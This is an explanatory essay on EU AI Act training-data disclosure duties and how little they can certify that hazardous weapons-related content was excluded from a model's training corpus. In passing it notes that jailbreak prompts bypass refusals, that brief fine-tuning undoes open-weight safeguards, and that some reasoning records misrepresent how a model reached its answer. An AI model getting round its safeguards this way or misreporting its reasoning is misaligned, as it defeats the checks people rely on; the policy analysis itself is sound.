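# Training-data disclosure rules and what they can certify about hazardous content

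## What it means to say that a model was not trained on hazardous material

Training-data disclosure means publishing, or filing with a regulator, an account of the data used to train an AI model. Developers long did this voluntarily or not at all, but the European Union's AI Act now requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the model's training content. The Act uses "provider" to mean the company or body that develops a model and places it on the market, and "general-purpose" to describe a model that can do many different tasks and that other firms can build into many products.

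Most of the demand for training-data disclosures came from people worried about copyright and privacy, but the disclosures can also be used for safety. A model's training corpus is all the data it learns from, in every stage of training. Some developers try to keep the corpus free of text that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. An exclusion claim is a statement that a defined class of hazardous content stayed out of a model's training corpus. How much such a claim can mean depends on how the corpus is built.

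### How developers make a training corpus

A large language model learns by predicting the next token, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one, across an enormous number of examples. Developers count training text in tokens rather than words. An automated data pipeline collects, cleans, filters, generates and mixes this material. Commercial developers mostly keep their pipelines private, so open projects provide the clearest view. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such project for the Allen Institute for AI.

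The developers started with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which contained 252.6 billion documents. They first used simple rules to remove pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. They then removed exact copies, near copies and passages repeated across pages, in three passes, which left 9.7 billion. Finally, they used small classifiers (programs that assign each item to a category) to sort every page into one of 24 topics and one of 20 quality bands.

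The team then used test scores to decide how much of each kind of data to use. They trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture, measured how well each model answered test questions, and fitted equations to predict which mixture would work best for the full-sized model. They discarded poor pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. The resulting dataset had 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents, with web pages supplying about three quarters.

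That was pretraining, the first and longest stage. A shorter stage, midtraining, added 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, coding and reasoning. More than half of those tokens were synthetic data, meaning text written by an AI model. In post-training, the model learned from sample answers to imitate, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

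Newer corpora are larger and more synthetic. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a pretraining corpus of 22 trillion tokens, of which models wrote roughly 10 trillion. The team did not check most of that synthetic text, even for correctness. It did not compare the mathematical solutions with reference answers or run the generated code. During reinforcement learning, the largest model also used tools such as a search engine, so its training exposed it to whatever its searches returned.

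Nobody could read all this data. At one minute per document, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, one person would need about 32,000 years to read Olmo 3's 3.87 billion documents. People read samples instead. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed weapons-related text from a corpus at the AI company Anthropic. A classifier scored every document, and the researchers looked at some of the flagged documents by hand.

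Developers also reuse one another's data. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a small model whose training run is meant to be fully auditable, and its roughly 450 billion tokens come from existing public datasets. Its developers relied on the quality filters already applied to those datasets and did no quality filtering or deduplication of their own. An outsider can trace where every document came from, but that doesn't show whether anyone checked the documents for hazardous text.

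### What counts as hazardous

Here, hazardous content means material that would help someone cause mass harm, whether or not it is lawful to possess or publish. It differs from four other kinds of material that developers try to exclude or at least account for: illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material; copyrighted text, which may require permission to use; personal data, which can compromise the privacy of the people described; and offensive text, which can upset readers. A page can fall into several of these categories, but a filter built for one does not reliably detect another.

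To remove personal data from Olmo 3's collection of academic PDFs, Ettinger and colleagues checked whether each document was of a type "intended for public dissemination". This test suits privacy because it excludes bank statements and keeps conference papers, but it would also keep a paper on how to make a virus spread more easily.

A lawful study from a university laboratory of how a virus adapts to a new host is the first hard case for the definition. Vaccine developers need such studies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this kind of research dual-use because it can serve both medicine and weapons development. By the definition above, the paper is hazardous if it would give real help towards mass harm, but experts will disagree about how much help counts as real.

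Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tried to sort biological material into three tiers by risk in *BioTIER*, a set of test prompts from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The narrowest tier covers matters such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens or evading the screening of DNA orders, and they recommend keeping it out of training data altogether. The middle tier includes general methods of virus engineering, which they would restrict to models that only vetted scientists can use. They would keep everything else in biology open to all, including high-level discussion of risky subjects. They concede that there is currently no sharp boundary between risky and safe material, only a gradient.

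So the virology paper might fall in the middle tier. One developer could keep it and another remove it, and both could truthfully report that they had excluded hazardous biology. The choice of what to exclude can also affect a lot of material. Marshall and colleagues think their top tier is a minute share of biomedical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) chose to remove too much rather than too little, and their word-list filter removed 8.42 percent of all documents in a pretraining corpus drawn largely from the general web.

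The second case is a terrorist manual that a government has banned. The manual is both illegal and written to do harm, but the ban and the hazard do not cover the same material. The ban applies to the whole manual, including chapters of ideology that would not help anybody build anything, and only within that government's jurisdiction. The hazard comes from the technical pages and exists wherever they are available. If the instructions do not work, the manual may be hardly hazardous and still be a crime to own. Removing every copy of the manual because the law requires it also does not remove the same instructions from a lawful chemistry text.

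Harmless facts that become hazardous only in combination are an even harder case. Someone who combines the right supplier's catalogue, textbook chapter on growing cells and equipment guide may have much of a dangerous procedure. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes splitting a harmful task into its components (procurement, cultivation, purification, the use of special equipment) and having experts judge how often each one serves harmful ends. It acknowledges that some harmful applications may not divide so cleanly. A filter that scores documents one at a time cannot detect the combination, and removing every ingredient would mean removing much of ordinary science. A definition of hazardous material that applies only to individual items does not cover hazards that arise from the set. An exclusion claim can therefore be true of every document in the corpus even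 though a capable model could still piece together the dangerous procedure.

Another approach sorts data by what a model might learn from it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, which rank pathogen data by how much it is expected to contribute to dangerous capabilities. The vast majority of biological data would fall in level zero and have no restrictions. Level one already includes genetic sequences of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. The scheme usefully names types of data that a specialist can recognise, though Bloomfield and colleagues call their assignment of data to levels preliminary.

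### Describing, asserting, verifying, certifying

Discussions of training data often run together four different acts.

A description of training data tells readers what the data contains, including its sources, dates, languages and quantities. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) audits such descriptions. It applies 24 indicators from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how open developers are, to the pretraining documentation of 41 model releases. A good description is useful, but it does not establish what is absent from the data. For example, web pages make up 76.1 percent of Olmo 3's tokens, and that figure would hardly change if those pages included a working weapons recipe.

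Saying that a model was not trained on certain material is a stronger claim, because one counterexample refutes it. The clearest examples come from models trained on biological sequences rather than prose. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Evo 2, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, and ESM3-open, whose developers left out a large set of viral proteins. A virologist could work out what belongs in at least the first of these categories. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) is less specific about a language model whose developers ran a classifier to detect "policy-prohibited data". Readers learn that some filtering took place, but they would need to know what the policy prohibits to tell what the developers meant to exclude.

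Verification is a check by someone outside the developer that does not rely on the developer's word. Searching the training corpus might qualify if the corpus is public, but reading the developer's account of its filter does not, however detailed it is.

Certification goes further, since it is meant to let other people rely on the result without repeating the check. The international vocabulary for this predates the AI debate and is quite strict. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces the ISO/IEC 17000 definition of an attestation as a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are fulfilled. A company's attestation to its own work is called a declaration. Gaia-X's *Certification*, also following the standard, uses "certification" only for attestation by a third party. The 2020 edition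 (ISO, 2020) added separate entries for verification, decision and independence, so the standard-setters evidently thought these should be kept distinct.

An attestation needs specified requirements, and "no dangerous material" does not specify any. According to a note to the definition, an attestation does not by itself give a legal guarantee. It conveys assurance, and how much depends on the checking that supports it. A public summary that a provider writes about its own model is at best a declaration, and if it only lists sources, it is a description.

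### Why a developer would want the claim, and what it assumes

A claim that a model was not trained on hazardous material is attractive because the alternatives are weak. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that bypass the refusals. The problem is worse for open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download and alter. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo existing protections. Hazardous knowledge is also hard to remove after training. Chen and colleagues note that unlearning methods can leave some of it behind or damage the model's other abilities.

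In an inability argument, a developer claims that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful task, even if someone asks it to or alters it. EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance*, which shares its title with the group's paper, gives the intuition that a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to help with a bomb if it never learned how bombs work. Developers could include such an argument in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. They would naturally support the inability argument by claiming that hazardous material was excluded from training.

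To get from a published document to that conclusion, a reader has to accept five premises.

1. **The document names the hazardous class and says that the developer removed it.** A list of sources does not do this, and neither does a general reference to safety filtering. Even a careful developer may name a stand-in. O'Brien and colleagues built their word list from documents associated with a public test of "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning related but harmless facts, so what they can strictly claim to have targeted is the proxy.

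2. **Its authors know what the corpus contains.** They have not read it. They know it through counts, samples, classifiers and the documentation of datasets that other people assembled, and a growing part of it is text that no person wrote.

3. **The filter removed nearly all of the class.** Every filter misses something, and some of what it misses may matter more than the bulk of what it catches. Chen and colleagues are candid on the point when they describe their filtered dataset as containing only harmless content "as determined by the classifier".

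4. **An outsider can check.** If nobody can, the first three premises may all be true and the public still has only the developer's word. EleutherAI's post complained that some providers reported filtering their data for safety but that none described their methods.

5. **A model without the data lacks the capability.** This is a claim about learning, and no inspection of a corpus can settle it. A model might work out what it never read, or a user might supply the missing text in a prompt; O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them in that way. Bloomfield and colleagues state the assumption openly for biological models: their levels presuppose that data confers capabilities closely related to the information in it. If models turn out to generalise well enough from more limited types of data, they write, the framework will need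 revision.

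## What the EU's public training-data summary must contain

A claim that a developer excluded hazardous material from its training data needs a document that names the class of material and states that the developer removed it. The compulsory fields in the AI Act's public summary cover where the data came from and how the provider treated other people's rights in it, so a provider can complete them all correctly without mentioning lawful hazardous content.

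### The duty and the people it serves

Article 53(1)(d) of the Act obliges providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". They must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), where it follows 34 paragraphs of guidance. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) lists two companion documents from the same month, a Code of Practice and guidelines on which models the rules cover. Providers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must all use the template, including those who release their models under open-source licences.

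Recital 107 says the summary should help people with legitimate interests, "including copyright holders", to exercise and enforce their rights under Union law. (Recitals form the preamble to an EU law and guide its interpretation, but create no duties of their own.) Under the recital, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed", and the Commission should take account of trade secrets.

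The European Commission's notice expands on who might benefit. Copyright holders could find out whether a provider used their work, and individuals whether it collected their personal data. Companies that build products on a model could judge how diverse its data was. Users and competitors could learn whether one model supplied training data for another. The Commission comes closest to safety concerns when it briefly mentions its hope that researchers will study "the potential risks and harms associated with the data used".

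The Commission then decided most of the template's contents by requiring specific details only where people need them to exercise rights that Union law protects. It left the precise way in which providers curate their data confidential. A novelist who suspects that a company copied her books has a right to enforce, but a biosecurity researcher who suspects that a model was trained on too much material about enhancing viruses has no comparable right, despite having a good reason to ask. Hazard filtering is a form of curation, so providers can keep their precise filtering methods confidential.

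### What the provider has to disclose

The summary covers every stage of training, from pretraining to the last round of fine-tuning, and every kind of data, whether or not anyone owns rights in it. It leaves out documents that a finished model looks up while answering a question, unless the model also learns from them. Web pages that a model finds with a search tool during reinforcement learning seem to count, because the model learns from the attempt. However, the template has no specific field for such pages.

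Providers give general information in the first part of the form. They tick a size band for each modality, or type of data, such as text, images, audio or video. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The top of the middle band is ten thousand times its bottom, so OPEN-1B, with about 450 billion tokens, and Olmo 3, with 5.93 trillion, would both fall in it. The middle bands for other modalities are narrower but still wide, at 1 million to 1 billion images and 10,000 to 1 million hours of audio or video.

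These figures describe the data after pre-processing, which includes filtering. The provider gives no figure for the data before filtering, so a reader cannot work out how much a filter removed.

Providers also describe the types of content in general terms and give the languages and the date of the latest data collection. One of the Commission's examples of a content type is "scientific text". A reader couldn't tell from that description whether the corpus includes published papers on how viruses spread between mammals.

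The second part deals with sources, and the amount of detail depends on the kind of source.

| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Publicly available datasets | The name of each large dataset, with a link or, failing that, a description; a general description of the others. A dataset is large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data used in its modality |
| Data licensed commercially from rightsholders | Yes or no, and the modality |
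| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if they are publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Web pages collected by or for the provider | The crawlers (programs that gather web pages), their purpose and behaviour, the dates, the types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower |
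| User data | Whether the provider used conversations with its AI models or data from its other products, which products, and the modality |
| Synthetic data | Yes or no, the modality, and information about the models that produced it |
| Other sources | A description in words, for example of digitised books or examples written by paid workers |

If a provider trains on 12 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, the 3 percent threshold is 360 billion tokens. The provider may then leave a dataset of 300 billion tokens unnamed, although it is two thirds the size of OPEN-1B's whole corpus. There is also no limit on how much of the total may go unnamed. If all 12 trillion tokens came from forty public datasets of 300 billion each, the provider could describe them in general terms without naming any. The Commission forbids providers to split a dataset to get below the threshold, but many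 datasets are small to begin with.

Specialist collections are among the smallest. A hundred thousand technical papers at 10,000 tokens each come to 1 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of the 12 trillion. A size threshold makes sense for rightsholders who want to know the main sources of a provider's text, but it is a poor way to find hazardous material, which can be dangerous in very small amounts.

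Websites raise the same difficulty. If a provider's crawler gathers text from 10 million domains, the provider lists only the largest million, and a start-up with the same crawl lists only 1,000. A specialist website with a few hundred pages of laboratory methods would very probably be missing from both lists. The lists also reveal little about the websites they include, because the provider names only the domain and not the pages. A university's domain might cover both its virology department and its admissions office.

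The Commission recommends that providers answer questions about domains they have not listed, but they can decline any request. A publisher could ask whether a provider had scraped its journal. A biosecurity group might argue that it also has a legitimate interest in asking, but the recommendation focuses on protected works that rightsholders have put online.

Many providers will not have to list all their domains, because the domain list covers only pages that the provider collected itself or had someone collect for it. Common Crawl counts as a publicly available dataset, so a provider that takes web text from it names the archive without listing the sites. Three quarters of Olmo 3's pretraining data would be exempt from the domain list for this reason.

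The same field does include one of the few required disclosures that might reveal a hazard filter. A provider that used only part of a large public dataset must indicate "the general approach to selecting those parts". A provider that had removed pages about pathogens could reasonably mention it here. But another provider with the same filter could write only that it had kept good-quality English pages, which would also describe a general approach.

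The summary reveals even less about licensed data. A provider that had bought the entire archive of a scientific publisher would tick "yes" and "text". The Commission justifies this by pointing out that the rightsholders are parties to the contracts and so already know about the use. That is a fair answer to rightsholders, but nobody else can learn from the summary whether the archive included research on dangerous pathogens.

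For synthetic data, the provider names the models that generated it, if they are on the market, and links to their summaries where these exist. For other models, including its own unreleased ones, it gives some information, with a general description of their training data if it knows this and if rightsholders may need it. The template does not require the provider to say what text the models produced or what instructions they received. The K2 Team could therefore disclose its roughly 10 trillion tokens of model-generated text by ticking two boxes and naming a few models. Existing data that a model has cleaned or enriched, for instance by adding descriptions to images, does not count as synthetic data.

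Providers do not have to disclose how they mixed their sources. If a developer repeats a dataset seven times, as Olmo 3's developers did with their best pages, it looks the same in the summary as a dataset used once.

### The field on illegal content

The third part of the template covers data processing. In field 3.1, which covers copyright, providers describe how they respected authors who had reserved their works from text and data mining. Field 3.2, "Removal of illegal content", is the only compulsory field about keeping harmful material out. It contains some instructions and one box where providers describe in general terms the measures they took.

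The instructions for this field refer to "illegal content under Union law", and the European Commission names child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and the unauthorised use of intellectual property. The field therefore covers a banned terrorist manual, but not a lawful paper on how a virus adapts to a new host or a lawful chemistry text that contains the same instructions as the manual. A filter that removed the paper and the chemistry text would fall outside the field, however accurate it was, because both are legal to publish.

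The Commission also states that the measures in question do not include "data selection practices", and gives the example of selection that increases a model's capability. This most naturally refers to quality filters, such as the classifiers that sorted Olmo 3's web pages into 20 bands. A hazard filter aimed at lawful text is not a measure against illegal content, whether or not this exception applies to it. Arguably the exception does not apply, because developers use hazard filters to make a model less capable in one area.

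Even for illegal material, the field requires little. The Commission calls removal measures "advisable" where the data is likely to contain such material, and it exempts the details of business practices and trade secrets. Providers describe their measures but need not say how many items they removed, how they set their filter's cut-off, or what share of the illegal material it missed. An honest provider could write only that it used blocklists, keywords and classifiers, the Commission's own examples.

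Hazard filters rely on the same tools, which may mislead readers. Suppose two providers use the same sources and the same blocklists for illegal content, but only one also runs a classifier that removes methods for engineering viruses. Their entries in field 3.2 could match word for word, and so could their entire summaries, unless the filter removed enough to push a dataset or a website across a threshold. A reader therefore couldn't tell whether "we use classifiers to remove harmful material" refers to weapons.

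Providers can add information in the optional comment boxes that end most parts of the template and in field 3.3, which covers other information about data processing, including measures taken before or after training. The Commission intends field 3.3 for measures relevant to rights under Union law, which a hazard filter fits only loosely, but elsewhere in the notice it allows providers to go beyond the minimum. A useful entry would satisfy the first premise by defining the excluded class, perhaps with one of the tiers that Marshall and colleagues propose, describing the filter, and reporting the share of documents removed and an estimate of what remained.

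Providers can choose whether to include a statement about hazardous content in the summary. A blank field doesn't show whether a developer filtered such content, since it may have filtered carefully and preferred not to discuss it. The Commission expects providers to report accurately and in good faith, but any statement they include is still their own account of their work.

### New data, new versions and modified models

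Providers must publish the summary on their official website, and wherever they distribute the model, by the time they place the model on the EU market. If they later train the model on more data that changes what the summary should contain, they update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is "materially significant".

The test is whether new data would require a change to the summary, which is coarse. Adding a few thousand papers on pathogens to a corpus of several trillion tokens would not change any size band. If the papers came from a source the provider had already described, the summary might still be accurate as written.

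Several models can share one summary if its content would be identical for each. When a provider builds a new version of one of its existing models and the summary's content would differ, it can limit the new summary to the additional data and link to the original summary. If a company modifies someone else's model so much that the Act treats the company as a provider, it reports only the data it used for the modification and names the original model.

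This spares companies from having to describe data they may never have seen, but it can leave most of a model's training undescribed. Suppose one firm released a large model in Europe in 2024, and another modifies it in 2026 with a small set of legal documents. The second firm's summary covers the legal documents and names the older model. The first firm has until 2 August 2027 to publish its own summary, and until it does, the only summary describes a small, harmless part of the model's training data. The first firm may also leave gaps in its summary where the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to recover, provided that it states and justifies them.

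### Dates, fines and what the AI Office checks

The duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules and demand corrections. The fine for non-compliance can reach 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

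These penalties are serious, but the duty they enforce is narrow. The European Commission says in the notice that the AI Office may verify whether a provider has filled in the template correctly. Following Recital 108, the Office will not go through the data work by work or check whether a provider used specific content. A provider could be fined for omitting the domain list or leaving a compulsory box blank. But the Office does not commit to searching a corpus for material that a provider says it removed, so its acceptance of a summary does not certify what was in the data, let alone what was absent from it.

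The first enforcement measures came within weeks. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a legal commentary, gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered the safety and security of models. The other covered training data and copyright, and went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. However, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that on 1 September the Commission confirmed a total of more than thirty companies across both subjects, so the number in the copyright group alone is uncertain.

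According to Mondaq, the Commission grouped the training summaries with copyright and asked its safety questions separately. This fits the Act, which has a different article requiring providers of the most advanced models to take extra steps to assess and reduce risks. Mondaq also notes that the AI Office can require providers to hand over documents beyond the public summary and can evaluate models itself. Providers do not have to publish those documents.

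### Why the form looks as it does, and who wants more

The Commission's first argument for the template is that it limits the burden on providers. Recital 107 calls for a form that is "simple" and "effective", and the duty applies to small companies as well as the largest laboratories. The Commission received over 430 responses to its first consultation and later took account of comments from 111 organisations and other interested parties, including providers, rightsholders, academics and public authorities. It concluded that the public should see the main sources, but that competitors should not be able to copy a provider's methods. A list of large datasets and websites gives authors and publishers a starting point, which many of them lacked before the Act.

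Safety is another reason to limit disclosure, though the Commission does not make this argument. A public list of everything a developer had removed as too dangerous would help people who wanted to misuse the material find it. That is a good reason not to publish the removed documents or their addresses, but a weaker reason to withhold the class of material, the kind of filter or the quantity removed, since none of these would help anyone find a protocol.

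A year before the template appeared, Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024), researchers at Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation, proposed a more demanding one in *Sufficiently detailed*. They wanted providers to list every dataset with its share of the total, so the 300 billion tokens in the example above would have had a name and a percentage. They also asked for a list of the top 5 percent of domains, or the top 100,000, weighted to show how much each contributed.

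Warso and colleagues' most relevant proposal for hazardous content would have required providers to describe filtering steps such as cleaning and "detoxifying". Providers would also have had to explain how they set the cut-off for including material, with enough detail for readers to understand why they had used each method. The final template contains nothing like this for lawful content. Warso and colleagues argued that trade secrets should not be a blanket reason to withhold information, and that researchers cannot verify claims about models whose data nobody has documented. They did not propose a separate entry for weapons-related material either, but a provider who filled in their form honestly would have found it hard to leave out a hazard filter.

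The European Parliament (2026) went much further for copyrighted works in a resolution of 10 March 2026. Members wanted an itemised list of each piece of protected content a provider had used, and said that merely naming such content does not reveal a trade secret. The resolution passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to the Parliament's procedure record, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*. The committee text behind it, the Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), also called for courts to presume that a provider who does not meet the transparency duties has used a rightsholder's work, unless the provider can show otherwise.

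The itemised list would test an exclusion claim better than anything in the current template, although nobody designed it with weapons in mind. Copyright arises without registration, as the Parliament's committee notes, so the list would cover most modern research papers and manuals. A specialist could search it for particular dangerous papers, and finding even one would disprove a claim to have removed them all. The list would miss material that isn't under copyright, such as works whose copyright has expired, and probably text written entirely by AI models, which the committee wants to keep outside copyright. It would also be very long. The Commission considers that Article 53(1)(d) requires only a summary, and that details of individual works go beyond that requirement.

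Members also asked the Commission to keep improving the template, and the committee wanted regular updates. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) defended the existing template as clear and uniform. It promised to review the notice and template "where necessary" and to explore more ways for rightsholders to obtain information. The Commission had reserved the option of a review before enforcement began in August 2026, but at the end of May it still offered the 24 July 2025 version for download. No revision appears to have followed by early October, so providers still have no compulsory field for reporting the removal of lawful hazardous content.

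## Data records that regulators can see and the public cannot

The AI Act also makes companies keep data records that go only to regulators or business customers. A regulator with a full account of a hazard filter could act on it even if the public never saw it. Such an account might come from the duties in Article 10 on data governance, Article 53(1)(a) on technical documentation, and Article 55 on the most advanced models.

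### Article 10 and high-risk systems

Article 10 contains the Act's most detailed data standards, but it applies to high-risk AI systems. The Act uses "system" for a finished application and "model" for a component that can be built into one. For example, software that ranks job applicants is a high-risk system, but the language model inside it is not one by itself.

The European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, covers training data, validation data (used to tune a model and choose between versions) and test data (held back to measure the result). All of it must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors in view of the system's purpose. In managing the data, providers must consider where it came from, how they labelled and cleaned it, what they assume it measures and whether it has gaps.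 They must also look for, and take steps to correct, biases that could endanger people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

Under these standards, providers assess data against the system's intended purpose. Suppose a company builds a system that helps hospitals diagnose viral infections, and trains it partly on the paper about how a virus adapts to a new host. The paper is accurate and relevant, so it meets the standards. Removing it might leave a gap that the company would have to address. The paper is dangerous because someone could use the system for a purpose its provider never intended, and Article 10 does not require providers to judge their data by that risk.

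These rules apply to a general-purpose model at most indirectly, when a company builds it into a high-risk system. The text is unclear about how far that company would have to examine the model's pretraining corpus. The company could hardly check several trillion tokens for representativeness, so in practice it would depend on what the model's provider told it.

Article 74(12) supports Article 10 by letting the national authorities that enforce product rules obtain full access to the data sets used to develop a high-risk system, where their work requires it. An inspector could therefore search the data instead of reading a description of it. The Act gives the AI Office no equally explicit right of access to the training corpus of a general-purpose model.

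The high-risk duties do not apply yet. KAN, a German body that deals with workplace safety standards, gives the Act's original general start date as 2 August 2026 in *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for assessing compliance. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

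The Omnibus also changed Article 10, which had allowed providers of high-risk systems, under strict conditions, to process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. The amendment moved that permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to providers of other AI systems and models, including general-purpose models. It allows these providers to use more data but does not require them to remove any.

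The amendment comes closer to an exclusion rule where it newly bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. If a system could foreseeably and reproducibly generate such images, its provider needs adequate safeguards, and the recitals list data cleaning as the first example. The safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. This is more demanding than the public summary's field on illegal content, because the provider must show results as well as describe its measures. But the ban does not cover help with weapons.

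### The technical file behind the public summary

Article 53(1)(a) requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain, including where the data came from and how the provider selected it, filtered it, and checked for unsuitable sources.

Providers who sign the Code of Practice can meet this duty by filling in a form. Oliver and Bommasani, who helped lead the working group on transparency, describe the form in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) as a way to put all the required information in one place. It covers topics from the model's architecture to its energy use, and the part on data is short. The recommended lengths of the written answers on data add up to 1,400 words, including 300 for how the provider obtained and selected the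 data, 300 for curation and 400 for detecting unsuitable sources.

Providers give the AI Office some answers that are more precise than those in the public summary. They report the amount of data to at least two significant figures, so Olmo 3's pretraining data would appear as 5.9 trillion tokens instead of somewhere between 1 billion and 10 trillion. This is still too coarse to show whether a corpus includes a specialist collection. Two significant figures round a corpus of 12 trillion tokens to the nearest trillion, so a collection of a billion tokens would be too small to show in the total. Providers also describe both the models and the methods they used to generate synthetic data, while the public summary does not require the methods.

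The entry on unsuitable sources is the most promising place to record a hazard filter. Providers describe any methods they used to detect sources that are unsuitable "considering the model's intended uses". Oliver and Bommasani's examples are illegal content, child sexual abuse material, intimate images made or shared without consent, and personal data that would be unlawful to use. The list is prefaced with "including but not limited to", so a provider may add lawful material. The compulsory field in the public summary covers only illegal content.

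It is doubtful that a provider has to add a hazard filter here. It could argue that methods for engineering viruses are unsuitable because nobody intends its model for weapons work, or that they are suitable because it intends the model to help biologists. The entry also concerns sources more than individual documents, so a provider could approve a large archive of biomedical papers, an excellent source by most standards, without considering the few papers in it that would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

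A provider could mention its hazard filter in this entry or in the curation entry, which requires a general description of how the provider processed the data. Oliver and Bommasani give the removal of advertisements as an example of filtering in the curation entry. Neither entry requires the provider to report what share of hazardous documents the filter caught, how many it removed, or a sample of what it kept. A provider with no measures against unsuitable sources would comply by saying so.

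The AI Office can request both entries, and national authorities can obtain them through the AI Office, for example to check a high-risk system built on another company's model. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and cover only what is strictly necessary for the authority's task at that time. Business customers who intend to build the model into their own products automatically receive the entry on curation, but not the one on unsuitable sources.

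These customers can also request further information needed to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Providers who signed the Code must normally answer within 14 days, though they may protect trade secrets. A company building an assistant for virology laboratories would have a commercial reason to find out whether the provider had removed virology papers from the training data, since their removal might make the product worse. The company could learn more about the filter than a biosecurity researcher, who has no right to see the documentation. Oliver and Bommasani encourage signatories to consider publishing some of the documentation, but leave the choice to the signatories.

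Signatories control the file's quality, protect it from unintended changes and keep old versions for ten years after they release the model. In a later investigation, the AI Office could compare what a provider wrote in 2026 with what it claimed afterwards, but it would still have to check separately whether the original entry was true.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from keeping this file if they release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it, and publish its parameters along with information on its architecture and use. They do not have to publish the training data to qualify. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, and exempt providers must still publish the training summary.

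The exemption reasonably spares small open projects some paperwork, and some of them, like Olmo 3, publish far more than the form requires. It works less well for hazardous content. Developers of open-weight models cannot rely on refusals, so they have the strongest reason to filter their data, but below the systemic-risk level they may not have to keep a standing record for the AI Office of how they did it.

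### Data filtering as a safety measure under Article 55

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning risk that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers of these models must evaluate them and assess and reduce the systemic risks. The European Commission expects these duties to apply to only a small number of providers.

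*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns this into detailed commitments for the companies that sign. Every signatory must consider four risks, the first of which is that a model might enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. The code defines this risk by its effects, such as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Lawful training text, such as a paper on virus engineering, therefore matters as much as a banned manual if it contributes to the same capability.

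Data filtering is the first of eight example safety mitigations listed in Measure 5.1. The others include filtering what users send and receive, training the model to refuse, and restricting access to vetted users. Samwald and colleagues illustrate data filtering with data that might give a model bad tendencies, such as records of reasoning that misrepresent how a model reached its answer, and do not mention weapons-related text there. A filter for such text clearly fits the measure, but providers do not have to use one and may rely on refusals and monitoring instead.

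The measures a provider chooses must be appropriate and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including attempts to jailbreak the model or fine-tune it for harm. The provider must justify its choice in a Model Report, which it normally sends to the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. The AI Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the provider first submits an interim report with its main justification. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions.

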